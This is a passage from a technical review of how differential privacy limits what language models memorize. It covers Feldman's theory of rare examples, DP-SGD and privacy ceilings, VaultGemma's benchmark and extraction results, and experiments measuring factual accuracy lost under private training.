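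The result holds only when data is scarce. With enough examples of every cluster, no singletons remain and a much smaller model is enough. The proofs also assume that subpopulations are independent, so that learning about one doesn't help predict another. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for natural language, but expect weaker versions of the result to hold without it. A web page about a chemist is mostly predictable from other pages, so the amount a model would have to store is probably much closer to the few unpredictable details than to the full text.

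### Who bears the cost

Limits on memorization don't affect everyone equally. Feldman calculated the cost of holding mem to at most 0.5 in a problem with ten classes and Zipf frequencies, for groups that differ in size or variety:

| Training examples | Subpopulations | Lowest possible error | Error added by the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
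| 50,000 | 25,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

If one model serves the groups in the first two rows, the smaller group already has the higher error, and the limit increases that error by more than twice as much as it increases the larger group's. The last row shows that a group can also lose more accuracy than another of the same size because its members are more varied.

Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, prove a more extreme result for differentially private learners with ε below 1.11. On some long-tailed data, such a learner that makes no mistakes on subpopulations it has seen more than once can have an overall error below 2.5%, while its error on the rare subpopulations is at least 50 percentage points higher. The overall error stays low because rare subpopulations make up a small share of the data.

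Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, measured such gaps in practice. They trained classifiers on handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500. Without differential privacy, the model reached 97% accuracy on 8s and 99% on 2s, which were still plentiful. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, it reached 98% on 2s but only 77% on 8s. The 8s produced larger gradients early in training, so the cap on each example's influence shrank their gradients more. A batch of 256 images also contained only two or three 8s, too few to stand out from the added noise. With the cap but no noise, accuracy on 8s was 93%, so most of the drop occurred only when the cap and noise were combined.

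Their language-model experiment comes closest to the problem of rare facts. They trained a small model to predict the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users, with and without DP (with weaker privacy than in the digit experiment). Overall accuracy was about 18% either way. But the private model used a smaller vocabulary, favored extremely popular words, and did worse for users with moderately large vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words. Overall accuracy hardly changed because popular words account for most correct predictions. Average loss hid the effect on rare biographies in the 4-bit training experiments for the same reason.

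The groups that lose accuracy may also get less privacy protection. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) computed a separate ε for each training example and found that groups with worse accuracy generally also had weaker privacy (higher ε). In CIFAR-10, the average ε for cats, the least accurate class, was 44% higher than for automobiles, the most accurate.

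### Evidence against a wider gap

Results from medical data are more mixed. In *Chasing Your Long Tails*, Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020) trained private models on intensive-care records and chest X-rays and measured their AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. When a simple linear model predicted deaths, which were rare, private training at ε = 3.54 lowered its AUC from 0.82 to 0.60. When the same type of model predicted stays of more than three days, which were about as common as shorter ones, its AUC fell only from 0.69 to 0.60.

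The gaps between white and Black patients, and between men and women, did not widen. Suriyakumar and colleagues think this is because the private models performed so poorly for everyone. They also found that, in the linear model that predicted deaths, adding privacy changed the group whose records most helped predictions about Black patients from Black patients to white patients.

Their X-ray results probably overstate how much privacy reduces accuracy. The AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.51 at an ε of about 174,000, which gives practically no privacy guarantee, so the training set-up must have caused much of the loss. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, did far better on a different set of chest X-rays. They started from a model pretrained on public photographs, used much larger batches and tuned the noise carefully.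 At ε = 8, their private model had an AUC of 0.892, against 0.900 without privacy. On another X-ray collection, they compared performance by patients' age, sex and race, and found that the gaps between groups were on average no larger than in non-private models.

In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) found that careful tuning did not reliably remove the unfairness, although a 2023 study by de Oliveira and colleagues had suggested it might. They tested six datasets at ε = 5, trying up to 384 combinations of settings. Tuning the private model directly sometimes gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness than reusing the non-private settings. The result also depended on the measure. On a dataset for predicting income, privacy widened the gap between men and women in accuracy but not in AUC, the measure that Berrada and colleagues used.

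The smaller group does not always lose more accuracy under private training. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports exceptions in two datasets and suggests that both a group's size and the complexity of its data matter. This agrees with Feldman's calculation, in which variety in the data reduces accuracy about as much as a shortage of examples does.

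A demographic group is also not a subpopulation in Feldman's sense. Most X-rays from a small group of patients may show conditions that are common in every group, and a private model can learn these from the many other examples. The model's average performance on the group can then stay the same while it gets worse at a condition that appears once in the data. Good results for demographic groups are weak evidence that private training preserves performance on rare facts.

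### From labels to facts

For factual questions, the "example" in Feldman's theory is a question and the "label" is its answer. Such questions are closer to Feldman's simplest model, in which no point resembles any other and memorizing a fact helps only when the same fact comes up again. Bird photographs are a poor analogy because a memorized photograph helps with other pictures of the same species, whereas one person's birthday doesn't help predict anyone else's.

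For isolated facts, τ₁ is the expected share of future questions that ask about a fact seen once in training. The theorem assumes that facts come up in questions as often as they do in the training data, which is doubtful for a chatbot. Someone who appears on a single web page may be in the news tomorrow, while users may never ask about thousands of others who also appear on only one page. If users mostly ask about well-known things, the loss from missing facts seen only once is smaller than the formula implies.

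The theorem also gives equal credit for every correct prediction, whether it completes the phone number from the old forum or names the chemist's birthplace. "Near-optimal" therefore means near-optimal at predicting everything in the data, including private details. A developer who wants the phone number forgotten isn't aiming for that optimum and cares only about the accuracy lost on public facts. Declining to answer also counts as an error, so the theorem doesn't show that a model without the fact must give a false answer, which requires a separate argument about hallucination.

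Language models also differ from the classifiers that Feldman set out to explain, which fit nearly all their training labels. Small language models miss most singleton facts even without privacy, so they already pay most of the price that τ₁ describes. For them the more important part of the theorem is its general form, which adds a similar term for points that appear ℓ times:

$$\tau_\ell = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\alpha\!\left[\alpha^{\ell+1}(1-\alpha)^{n-\ell}\right]}{\mathbb{E}_\alpha\!\left[\alpha^{\ell}(1-\alpha)^{n-\ell}\right]} .$$

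For a fact that appears ten times, with the same Zipf frequencies as before, this comes to about 9/n, or 19 times the figure for a singleton. Each moderately rare fact, the kind that private training probably damages most, therefore affects overall accuracy much more than a singleton does.

Memorizing even an isolated fact may help a model answer more than one question. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare data can help with new cases through composition, or combining things learned separately. A model that knows the chemist was born in Drammen, and that Drammen is in Norway, can name the country of birth even if no page states it. If the model never learned the town, it can't name the town or the country.

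*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports that language models can generalize from associations they first learned by rote. In the experiments, a model memorized pairs linked by a token and was then fine-tuned to give that token a meaning. This qualifies the earlier finding that a model trained on one fixed wording often can't use what it has memorized. Later training can sometimes make such a fact usable, but the model has to have learned the fact first.

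Memorization may also be hard to separate from reasoning inside the model. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied language models that had memorized wrong answers in a reasoning task where the right answer depends on an intermediate "bridge" entity. Erasing the bridge entity from the models' internal activity substantially harmed their recall of the memorized wrong answers, though it harmed correct reasoning on new cases more. The models recalled the wrong answers partly through the steps they used to reason, so suppressing memorization of single examples may also affect a model's other abilities.

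## What does differential privacy stop a model from learning?

Feldman's theorem puts a price on each fact that a learner misses, but it leaves open how many facts a private learner has to miss. For a singleton fact, the definition of differential privacy gives the answer, by the same step that limited the chemist's birthplace to about seven chances in a hundred. If a model trained without the record that states the fact answers correctly with probability p, then a model trained with it does so with probability at most

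$$e^{\varepsilon}\,p+\delta .$$

Feldman proves the same ceiling for a far weaker form of privacy, which hides only an example's answer, and only from someone who sees a single prediction. Here, p is the probability of the most likely answer given all the other data. With ten equally likely answers and ε = ln 6, or about 1.8, a private learner can be right about a singleton at most 60% of the time. The loss of accuracy is the same as when mem is limited to 0.5, the limit Feldman used to compare large and small groups.

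### The ceiling for a birthday

A model that has no information about somebody's birthday and picks a date at random is right with probability 1/365, or 0.27%. At VaultGemma's ε of 2, one record can raise that to at most 7.39/365, about 2%. (The δ of about one in ten billion is too small to matter here.)

The value of p depends on what the rest of the data reveals. If another page mentions the person's star sign, about 30 dates remain, so p rises to 1/30 and the ceiling to 25%. Differential privacy limits what one record adds to a model, but not what the model can learn from all the other records, even if the result is sensitive.

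The ceiling holds however someone questions the model. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016), which set out DP-SGD, assumes an attacker who has the model's parameters, knows exactly how training works and may even control the rest of the training data. More guesses do raise the ceiling, because they raise p. Five different dates from the model have a 5/365 chance of including the right one by luck, so the ceiling for five tries is about 10%.

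If several records state the birthday, group privacy applies. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, gives the standard rule: a procedure that is (ε, δ)-private for one record is (kε, ke^{kε}δ)-private for a group of k. The ceiling becomes

$$e^{k\varepsilon}\,p+k\,e^{k\varepsilon}\,\delta .$$

With two records, the ceiling for the birthday is e⁴/365, or about 15%. With three it is e⁶/365, or 110%, which rules nothing out. (Applying the definition to the wrong answers instead gives 99.8%, which is hardly more useful.)

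A fact that is harder to guess stays protected when it appears in more records. Suppose a model trained without the relevant pages would produce a certain ten-digit phone number one time in ten billion. If three records contain the number, the upper limit on the probability that the trained model produces it is still below one in five million, and the limit passes 100% only at eleven records. The phone number from the old forum is better protected than a birthday on the same page because it has more possible values. The calculation doesn't take into account how sensitive the number is.

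### Why the ceiling is not a forecast

A private model may still fail to learn a birthday it sees three times when the ceiling is above 100%. Small models usually fail to learn a fact from three mentions even without privacy. The ceiling also applies to every training procedure that satisfies the same ε and δ, including ones that leak far more than DP-SGD does.

A single (ε, δ) pair only loosely summarizes the privacy of a training run. Abadi and colleagues point out that the same noise satisfies infinitely many pairs, with a larger δ allowing a smaller ε. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) objects that this lets people reporting a guarantee choose a δ that makes ε look small. The 2020 US census instead used a very small δ, 10⁻¹⁰, and reported an alarming ε of 19.61. VaultGemma's δ is about as small, so the same training run would have a lower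 ε at the δ of 10⁻⁵ that Abadi and colleagues used in their worked example.

Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) show in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* that people who know only one (ε, δ) pair must allow for highly accurate attacks that a closer analysis rules out for most practical mechanisms. For a simple mechanism that adds Gaussian noise once and satisfies VaultGemma's pair, the exact ceiling for the birthday with k records is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + kμ). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and μ, about 0.33, is the largest shift that one record can cause, measured in standard deviations of the noise.

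| Records stating the birthday | Ceiling from the (ε, δ) pair and the group rule | Exact ceiling for plain Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 15% | 1.7% |
| 3 | none | 3.7% |
| 5 | none | 13% |
| 10 | none | 70% |

VaultGemma's ceilings will differ from both columns, because its training adds noise to random batches 100,000 times. But the comparison shows how much protection can remain when the general rule no longer guarantees any. Ganesh found that the general rule is similarly loose for DP-SGD itself. For a standard image-training set-up, the exact ε grew almost in proportion to group size, while the general rule's bound grew exponentially.

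### How DP-SGD works

A developer could in principle train a model normally and add noise to the finished parameters. Abadi and colleagues rejected this because there is generally no useful bound on how far one record can move the final parameters, and enough noise for the worst case would ruin the model. DP-SGD limits each record's influence during training instead. Each step goes as follows:

1. The algorithm draws a random batch. Every record enters it independently, with the same small probability.
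2. It computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient. Any gradient longer than a fixed length C shrinks to length C, and shorter ones stay as they are.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC to every coordinate. The number σ is called the noise multiplier.
5. It divides the total by the expected batch size b and updates the parameters with the result.
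6. A separate calculation, the privacy accountant, adds the step's privacy cost to a running total.

Writing gᵢ for the gradient of record i, and B for the batch, the noisy gradient is

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{b}\left(\sum_{i\in B} g_i\cdot\min\left\{1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right\}+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right).$$

Ordinary training often clips gradients, but usually after averaging them, which doesn't bound any one record's contribution. DP-SGD clips each record's gradient to a norm of at most C before summing, so no record can move the sum by more than C. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide to the method, scaling the noise to C ensures that it masks each record's contribution, and computing a separate gradient for each record is the slowest part of DP-SGD.

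The accountant affects only the proof, but a better proof lets developers use less noise for the same guarantee. Abadi and colleagues give the example of 10,000 steps with σ = 4 and batches of 1% of the data. The best earlier accounting method gave an ε of 9.34, while their method gave 1.26 for the same training.

The proof also depends on how the algorithm draws its batches. Most deep-learning software shuffles the data and goes through it in order, which is easier than drawing each record independently. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) report that many developers shuffled their data but published privacy figures that hold only for independent draws. The true privacy loss can be considerably higher, especially when σ is small. Chua and colleagues built a practical version of independent sampling that trims or pads each batch to a fixed size, and Google used it for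 VaultGemma.

### Why the signal of a rare fact gets lost

VaultGemma's settings show how often a fact stated in only one sequence appears during training. Google trained the model for 100,000 steps with an expected batch size of about 518,000 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.614. The 13 trillion training tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens, so each sequence entered about four batches during the run.

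In any one direction, the noise added at each step has a standard deviation of 0.614C, and a single sequence can shift the update by up to C. The noise would therefore hide a sequence poorly from an attacker who knew which batch it was in and could see that step's update. Much of the protection comes from random sampling. The sequence is used in about four steps that nobody can identify, while the algorithm adds noise in all 100,000. Because random noise partly cancels, its total standard deviation in one direction grows with the square root of the number of steps, to about 0.614C × √100,000, or 194C. The sequence contributes at most about 4C in total, roughly 2% of that.

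Common patterns easily survive the same noise. If a tenth of all sequences push the model in the same direction, they can contribute up to 51,800C in one step. Private training needs enormous batches because the noise stays the same size as the batch grows, so its share of the average shrinks. Developers track this with the *noise-batch ratio*, the amount of added noise relative to the batch size. Dividing VaultGemma's noise multiplier by its expected batch size gives about 1.2 in a million.

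These numbers give a rough estimate of how many sequences must state a fact before its signal is as large as the noise. If the clipped gradients of these sequences all pointed in exactly the same direction and went entirely toward learning the fact, k sequences would contribute about 4.1kC over the run, which equals the noise of 194C when k is about 48. In a real sequence, about a thousand other tokens share the same clipped gradient. If a tenth of the gradient went toward learning the fact, about 480 sequences would be needed.

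This estimate is based on the published settings and leaves out the optimizer, changes in the learning rate and forgetting, among other things. The model may also still answer incorrectly when the signal is as large as the noise. Even so, the estimate suggests that VaultGemma needs at least dozens of mentions, and more likely hundreds. A chemist with forty pages has slightly too few, even under the generous assumptions. In a small experiment with invented facts, Ramesh and Pruthi likewise found that GPT-2 learned none of them at ε of 13 or below, even with 60 repetitions in each pass through the data.

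### What counts as one record

All of these calculations count sequences, which correspond only loosely to pages or people. Google packed short documents together, so the chemist's department history may be in the same sequence as a recipe and a product review. DP-SGD clips the gradient of the whole sequence, so the birthplace and the recipe have to share a limited influence on the model. A 20,000-token article, by contrast, fills about 20 sequences. If it gives a person's birthday in both the introduction and the conclusion, two sequences contain the birthday, and the ceiling is 15% instead of 2%.

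Each time a document is sampled again, it adds more units. Google drew some documents up to seven times, although it drew those from most sources fewer than three times. For a page drawn seven times, the group rule gives an ε of 14, and e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million. At that ε, the guarantee sets no ceiling for a birthday, but the ceiling for the ten-digit phone number is still about 0.1%. The page's owner can't tell which case applies, because nobody outside Google knows how often it drew the page.

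A document-level guarantee would treat all the sequences from one document as a single record. It would therefore cover a long article split into several sequences and, if the developer grouped the copies, a document sampled more than once. It would not cover a copy of the document on another website.

User-level protection goes further by treating everything one person wrote as a single record. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) notes that protecting each text separately gives weaker protection to people who contribute more text. If someone mentions an illness in 200 messages, the illness appears in 200 separately protected records. *Differential Privacy Regularization* (2024) summarizes a comparison by Charles and colleagues of two ways to protect whole users. One clips each example's gradient separately and then calculates the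 resulting guarantee for everything a user wrote. The other samples users instead of examples, combines each user's gradients and clips the total. With the same amount of computation, the second tended to give stronger privacy and better models, particularly under strict privacy requirements.

In its announcement of *VaultGemma*, Google agrees that user-level protection would be the better choice wherever data maps clearly onto users. Private messages and search histories map this way, but most web pages don't, and the person a page exposes is often not its author. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that this is a basic problem with applying differential privacy to language. The guarantee protects a person about as well as withholding that person's data would. If three friends discuss somebody's divorce, removing everything the divorced person wrote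 leaves the friends' messages in the data. User-level protection limits each friend's influence on the model separately, but the divorce appears in all three friends' records.

### What gets through

Google tested its VaultGemma model on about a million training samples and found no memorization, but Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026) found some by choosing their passages differently.

*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* uses 14,460 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of training text. Each passage occurs there at least five times, and its first 50 tokens have only one continuation in the collection. The paper includes only passages whose endings a model could produce from at least some opening, and it excludes endings that repeat themselves.

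VaultGemma reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 7.6% of these passages, or about 1,100 of them. Gemma 2 2B, a non-private model with a similar training recipe, did so for 10.9%, and Llama 3.2 1B, a non-private Meta model of VaultGemma's size, for 10.7%. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8% and Gemma 2 2B's to 13.6%. Private training therefore reduced copying of frequent passages by about 30%, although Gemma 2 2B's larger size may explain some of the gap between it and VaultGemma.

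Both tests are compatible with the guarantee. Google's sample was drawn evenly from the training data, so it consisted mostly of passages that occur once or a few times, where the guarantee is strong. The test was still meaningful because the non-private Gemma models reproduced some of their samples. At a rate of 7.6%, even a hundred passages like those of Diwan and colleagues would have produced about eight matches, so Google's sample presumably contained very few such passages.

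Five occurrences would not explain the copying of text that is impossible to guess, because the group rule limits the probability of reproducing such a passage from five sequences to about 1 in 80,000. Yet VaultGemma completed the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of characters with no predictable pattern. The hash probably occurred in many more than five training sequences, since five is only the minimum count in the Pile and Google's web data may hold further copies. Other passages may have been partly predictable. Running the same test on similar passages from outside the training data would have shown how much of the 7.6% was guesswork, but Diwan and colleagues did not do this.

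They also looked for personal data with 200 queries such as "Email address of {name} is", and in two cases they could match the output to a real person. One answer gave the name, employer and working email address of a council employee in London. This is weak evidence of a leak, because VaultGemma's training data is not public and nobody outside Google can check whether it included those details. The name was also a common one, and council email addresses tend to follow a pattern. Only the country code of the phone number in the same answer was confirmed.

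The 1% rate also means little. Diwan and colleagues combined six templates with ten first names to make 60 different prompts, and set the model to give its single most likely answer each time. The 200 queries therefore produced at most 60 different answers, and the two matches could be the same answer counted twice. They did not run a non-private model for comparison, and they write that the result is not calibrated evidence of memorization.

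### Sorting facts by the number of records

According to Google's announcement, if only one training sequence contains a fact, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact", but if many do, it can generally supply it. The first claim follows from the mathematics of differential privacy, at least when the rest of the data doesn't reveal the fact. The second is an expectation about how well the model learns, because differential privacy doesn't require a model to learn anything.

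Differential privacy limits what a model can learn according to how many records contain a fact, regardless of whether the fact is private. A model may learn a home address that data brokers have copied onto hundreds of pages, but not a chemist's public birthplace that appears on only one. Stricter settings would raise the number of records required, but the test would still be how many there are. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* objects that "the need for privacy does not diminish with in-group size". A secret that a whole community shares can still be a secret from everyone else, yet differential privacy would let a model learn it once enough records contained it.

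## How much factual accuracy does private training cost?

Most of what researchers know about how private pretraining affects factual accuracy comes from VaultGemma. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) describes it as the only publicly available language model pretrained with DP-SGD. VaultGemma correctly answers 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, the trivia set that Kandpal and colleagues used. Gemma 3 1B, a non-private Google model of the same size, answers 40% correctly, and GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019, answers 6%.

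VaultGemma therefore answers nearly three quarters fewer trivia questions correctly than Gemma 3. This could mean private training damages factual knowledge in particular, or makes the model worse at everything.

### Benchmark scores

TriviaQA is the only one of the seven benchmarks in *VaultGemma* on which random guessing scores close to zero. On the other six, the model picks from a few options, so guessing scores 25% to 50%. The last column of the table adjusts for this by taking the points Gemma 3 scores above guessing and giving the share of those points that VaultGemma loses.

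| Benchmark | What it tests | Guessing | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 25 | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 | 89% |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 0 | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 | 72% |
| HellaSwag | Most plausible continuation | 25 | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 | 61% |
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | 25 | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 | 42% |
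| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions on a passage | 50 | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 | 36% |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 50 | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 | 34% |
| SocialIQA | Social situations | 33 | 46.16 | 49.28 | – | 20% |

VaultGemma scores 12 points lower than Gemma 3 on ARC-Challenge and 29 points lower on TriviaQA. But it has lost nearly all of Gemma 3's ability on ARC-Challenge, because it beats guessing by only 1.5 points, which could be luck on a test of about 1,200 questions. It may do just as badly on BoolQ, where about 62% of the answers are "yes", so always answering "yes" would match its score.

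The loss clearly extends beyond facts. ARC-Challenge requires some scientific knowledge, but VaultGemma loses 61% of the lead on HellaSwag, which mostly requires a sense of what normally happens next in an everyday scene.

Some of the published figures look doubtful. GPT-2's score of 39.78 on ARC-Challenge is higher than Gemma 3's, although GPT-2 is 20 points behind on the easier questions from the same source. Google's model card for VaultGemma lists the HellaSwag score as a result with ten worked examples in the prompt, while the technical report lists the same score with none.

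In its VaultGemma announcement, Google estimates that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years ago. This estimate is fair on average but fits individual benchmarks poorly. VaultGemma scores lower than GPT-2 on HellaSwag and PIQA but almost twice as high on TriviaQA. GPT-2's training data excluded Wikipedia, which may explain some of the TriviaQA gap.

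None of these gaps measures the effect of privacy alone, because VaultGemma has no counterpart trained the same way without privacy. Gemma 3 1B is the same size but was trained with a newer recipe and a different mix of data. Gemma 2 2B shares VaultGemma's data mix but is about twice as large. These differences probably favor the non-private models, so the accuracy lost to privacy at a fixed model size is likely somewhat smaller than these gaps.

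Private training likely reduces factual accuracy more when the amount of compute is fixed, because it needs such large batches. Ramesh and Pruthi cite scaling laws from McKenna and colleagues in which the optimal model size for 10²² operations is about 100 million parameters with privacy and about 10 billion without it.

### Writing articles from memory

Short test questions don't show what a private model does when it writes freely. Ramesh and Pruthi had several models write Wikipedia articles from their titles. Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each text into separate claims and checked each one against the real article. A text's *FactScore* is the percentage of its claims that the checker finds supported.

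They used 124 articles on AI topics such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and 231 Wikipedia articles created after 2020 on scientific topics such as malaria therapy and follicular drug delivery. They also sampled 250 older Wikipedia articles at random.

| Articles | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2B (first generation) | VaultGemma 1B | GPT-2 XL 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 51.9 | 49.4 | 49.6 | 43.2 | 27.7 |
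| Science | 50.4 | 50.3 | 51.4 | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Random | 26.6 | 28.7 | 29.3 | 22.0 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma scores below every other Gemma model on all three sets, and the differences are statistically significant. The most striking result is on the science set, where VaultGemma is level with GPT-2 XL (p = 0.75), a 2019 model that is six years older and trained on far less data. VaultGemma probably trained on these articles, whereas GPT-2 XL is too old to have done so. Many of the topics are older than their articles, though, so GPT-2 XL could have learned something about them elsewhere. When Ramesh and Pruthi compared only each model's worst text on each topic, GPT-2 XL was ahead by about 4 points.

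The losses are much smaller than on TriviaQA. VaultGemma's score is 13% below Gemma 2 2B's on AI, 21% below on science and 23% below on the random articles. One reason is that free-form writing doesn't require any particular fact, so a model can produce easy claims instead of hard ones. A title such as "BLOOM (language model)" also reveals part of the answer, which helps explain how GPT-2 XL scored 28% on AI products that mostly didn't exist when it was trained.

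The loss is smallest on the AI articles, many of which cover companies and products that are widely discussed online. This is consistent with private training mainly removing facts that have few mentions, but it is only weak evidence because Ramesh and Pruthi did not count mentions for these articles.

They assume that the Gemma models' training data probably included all of these articles. That can't be true of the whole AI set, because Google published Gemma 2 in 2024 and the set includes an article on GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The comparison with Gemma 2 2B is safer than the one with Gemma 3, because Gemma 2 2B's training data has roughly the same gaps as VaultGemma's.

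### Teaching an existing model new facts

Fine-tuning allows a better-controlled test, because researchers can train the same starting model with and without privacy. Ramesh and Pruthi used GPT-J 6B, whose public training data ends in 2020. They fine-tuned it on 20,355 Wikipedia articles: the AI and science sets, plus 20,000 others that GPT-J had probably already seen. They trained one version without privacy protection and others with privacy budgets of ε = 16 and ε = 8. Another control, fine-tuned without privacy on only the familiar articles, could learn the task format but none of the new facts.

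| GPT-J 6B | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned on familiar articles only | 30.3 | 52.6 |
| Fine-tuned on all articles, no privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned on all articles, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned on all articles, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Without privacy, fine-tuning raised the FactScore by 4.8 points on AI and 4.0 on science. Private fine-tuning at ε = 16 achieved 19% of the AI gain and 38% of the science gain. At ε = 8, it achieved 35% of the science gain, but the AI score fell slightly below that of the original GPT-J.

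These shares are rough. If gains are measured from the control that learned only the format, the private models keep 47% of the AI gain at ε = 16 and 18% at ε = 8. For science, they keep 29% at ε = 16 and 26% at ε = 8. The 95% confidence interval around each score is about 3 to 5 points either way, which is as large as the gains. Paired tests, which are more sensitive, showed significant losses in every case except ε = 16 on AI (p = 0.079). That loss became significant when the researchers treated every generated text as a separate observation.

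The results also depend on the choice of checker. With a checker based on a DeepSeek model, the science scores were 48.6 without private training, 47.5 at ε = 16 and 46.9 at ε = 8. When the researchers raised the temperature setting from 0.3 to 0.7, which makes the generated text more random, the three scores were 45.5, 45.5 and 45.8, so the loss disappeared.

Human raters found a clearer difference. Five computer science graduate students rated claims about AI topics from the non-private model and the ε = 16 model. Ramesh and Pruthi chose 15 topics on which both models had a FactScore of at least 50%, and 15 on which both scored lower. In the higher-scoring group, the average truth rating fell from 0.51 without privacy to 0.43 with it, and the share of claims supported by the article fell from 0.54 to 0.32. In the lower-scoring group, the truth rating barely changed (from 0.18 to 0.17),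 but the share of supported claims fell from 0.19 to 0.09.

The automatic checker may therefore understate how much factual accuracy is lost through private training. It also agreed less with the annotators about the private model's claims. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with two annotators was 0.23 and 0.34 for the private model, and 0.49 and 0.48 for the non-private one.

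A more serious problem is that the private and non-private runs differed in more than privacy. The non-private run used batches of 8 for 15 passes through the data, while the private runs used batches of 4,096 for 20 passes, so the non-private model received 384 times as many updates. Ramesh and Pruthi partly compensated by making the fine-tuned weights count for more in the private runs. Large batches are normal in private training, so the comparison may reflect how people use the two methods. But without a non-private run at the larger batch size, we can't tell how much of the lost accuracy is due to the noise.

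The paper is also unclear about what the privacy guarantee covered. It gives the privacy unit as a sequence of 512 tokens in one place and as a whole document in another. For an article longer than 512 tokens, a document-level guarantee would be considerably stricter.

### Fewer true claims or more false ones?

A FactScore falls if a model makes more false claims, but also if it makes fewer true ones. Ramesh and Pruthi conclude that private models do more than omit what they failed to learn, and "actively generate incorrect content instead". Their own counts support a weaker conclusion. After grouping near-identical claims, they report these totals:

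| Model | AI: supported | AI: unsupported | Science: supported | Science: unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 1,198 | 1,992 | 2,896 | 2,417 |
| ε = 16 | 1,103 | 2,002 | 2,467 | 2,128 |
| ε = 8 | 1,019 | 2,011 | 2,378 | 2,222 |

On the AI articles, the number of supported claims fell by 15% at ε = 8, while the number of unsupported claims hardly changed. On science, both numbers fell, but supported claims fell further. The private models' texts were also about 5–11% shorter. The error rate therefore rose mainly because the models made fewer true claims, not more false ones. Readers are still worse off, since a larger share of what the models write is wrong.

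For example, when asked about AlphaEvolve, a Google coding system from 2025, the non-private model correctly described it as a model but wrongly claimed that it generates molecular structures. Both private models described it as a video game.

Private fine-tuning does not seem to have made GPT-J less accurate on material from its original training. On the 250 random articles, which were probably in that training data, the FactScore was 29.7 before fine-tuning, 30.4 after non-private fine-tuning, and 29.5 after private fine-tuning at ε = 16 and 30.6 at ε = 8.

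In another check, Ramesh and Pruthi fine-tuned the models without the new articles and then tested them on those articles. This time the private models scored higher than the non-private one. On AI, the private models scored 36.7 (ε = 16) and 37.4 (ε = 8), and the non-private model scored 32.7. On science, the private models scored 53.8 and 52.6, and the non-private model scored 49.0. At least two of the science averages must be wrong, because they are too high to be consistent with the quartiles printed beside them, but the private models' medians are also higher. If the order is right, private training did not make the models generally less factual, and the non-private model did better in the main experiment because it learned more from the new articles.

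Ramesh and Pruthi argue against the simplest version of this explanation, that the private models learn nothing and fall back on GPT-J's existing knowledge. The private models' predictions differed from the original GPT-J's more on the new articles than on familiar ones, so fine-tuning had some effect. They also argue that the private models hallucinate more than the original on new topics, but their main results show this in only one of four comparisons (ε = 8 on AI), and they concede that it could be statistical noise.

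Neither the training loss nor the fluency of the output would have revealed the problem. At ε = 8 the training loss fell steadily, but the model's score on AI never rose above the original's. The researchers also measured the *perplexity* of the generated texts, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each next word. Texts from the ε = 16 model often had both lower perplexity and lower FactScores than texts from the non-private model. Earlier studies of private language models often used perplexity to judge how useful a model was, so their results aren't evidence about factual accuracy.

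### How much repetition overcomes the noise?

If private models mainly fail to learn, enough repetition should help. Ramesh and Pruthi tested this with 30 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country called Zephyria. Five facts appeared once in each pass through the data, five appeared 3 times, and the rest appeared 7, 15, 30 or 60 times. They trained GPT-2 for 15 passes, so the most frequent facts appeared 900 times in total. A fact counted as learned if the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.5.

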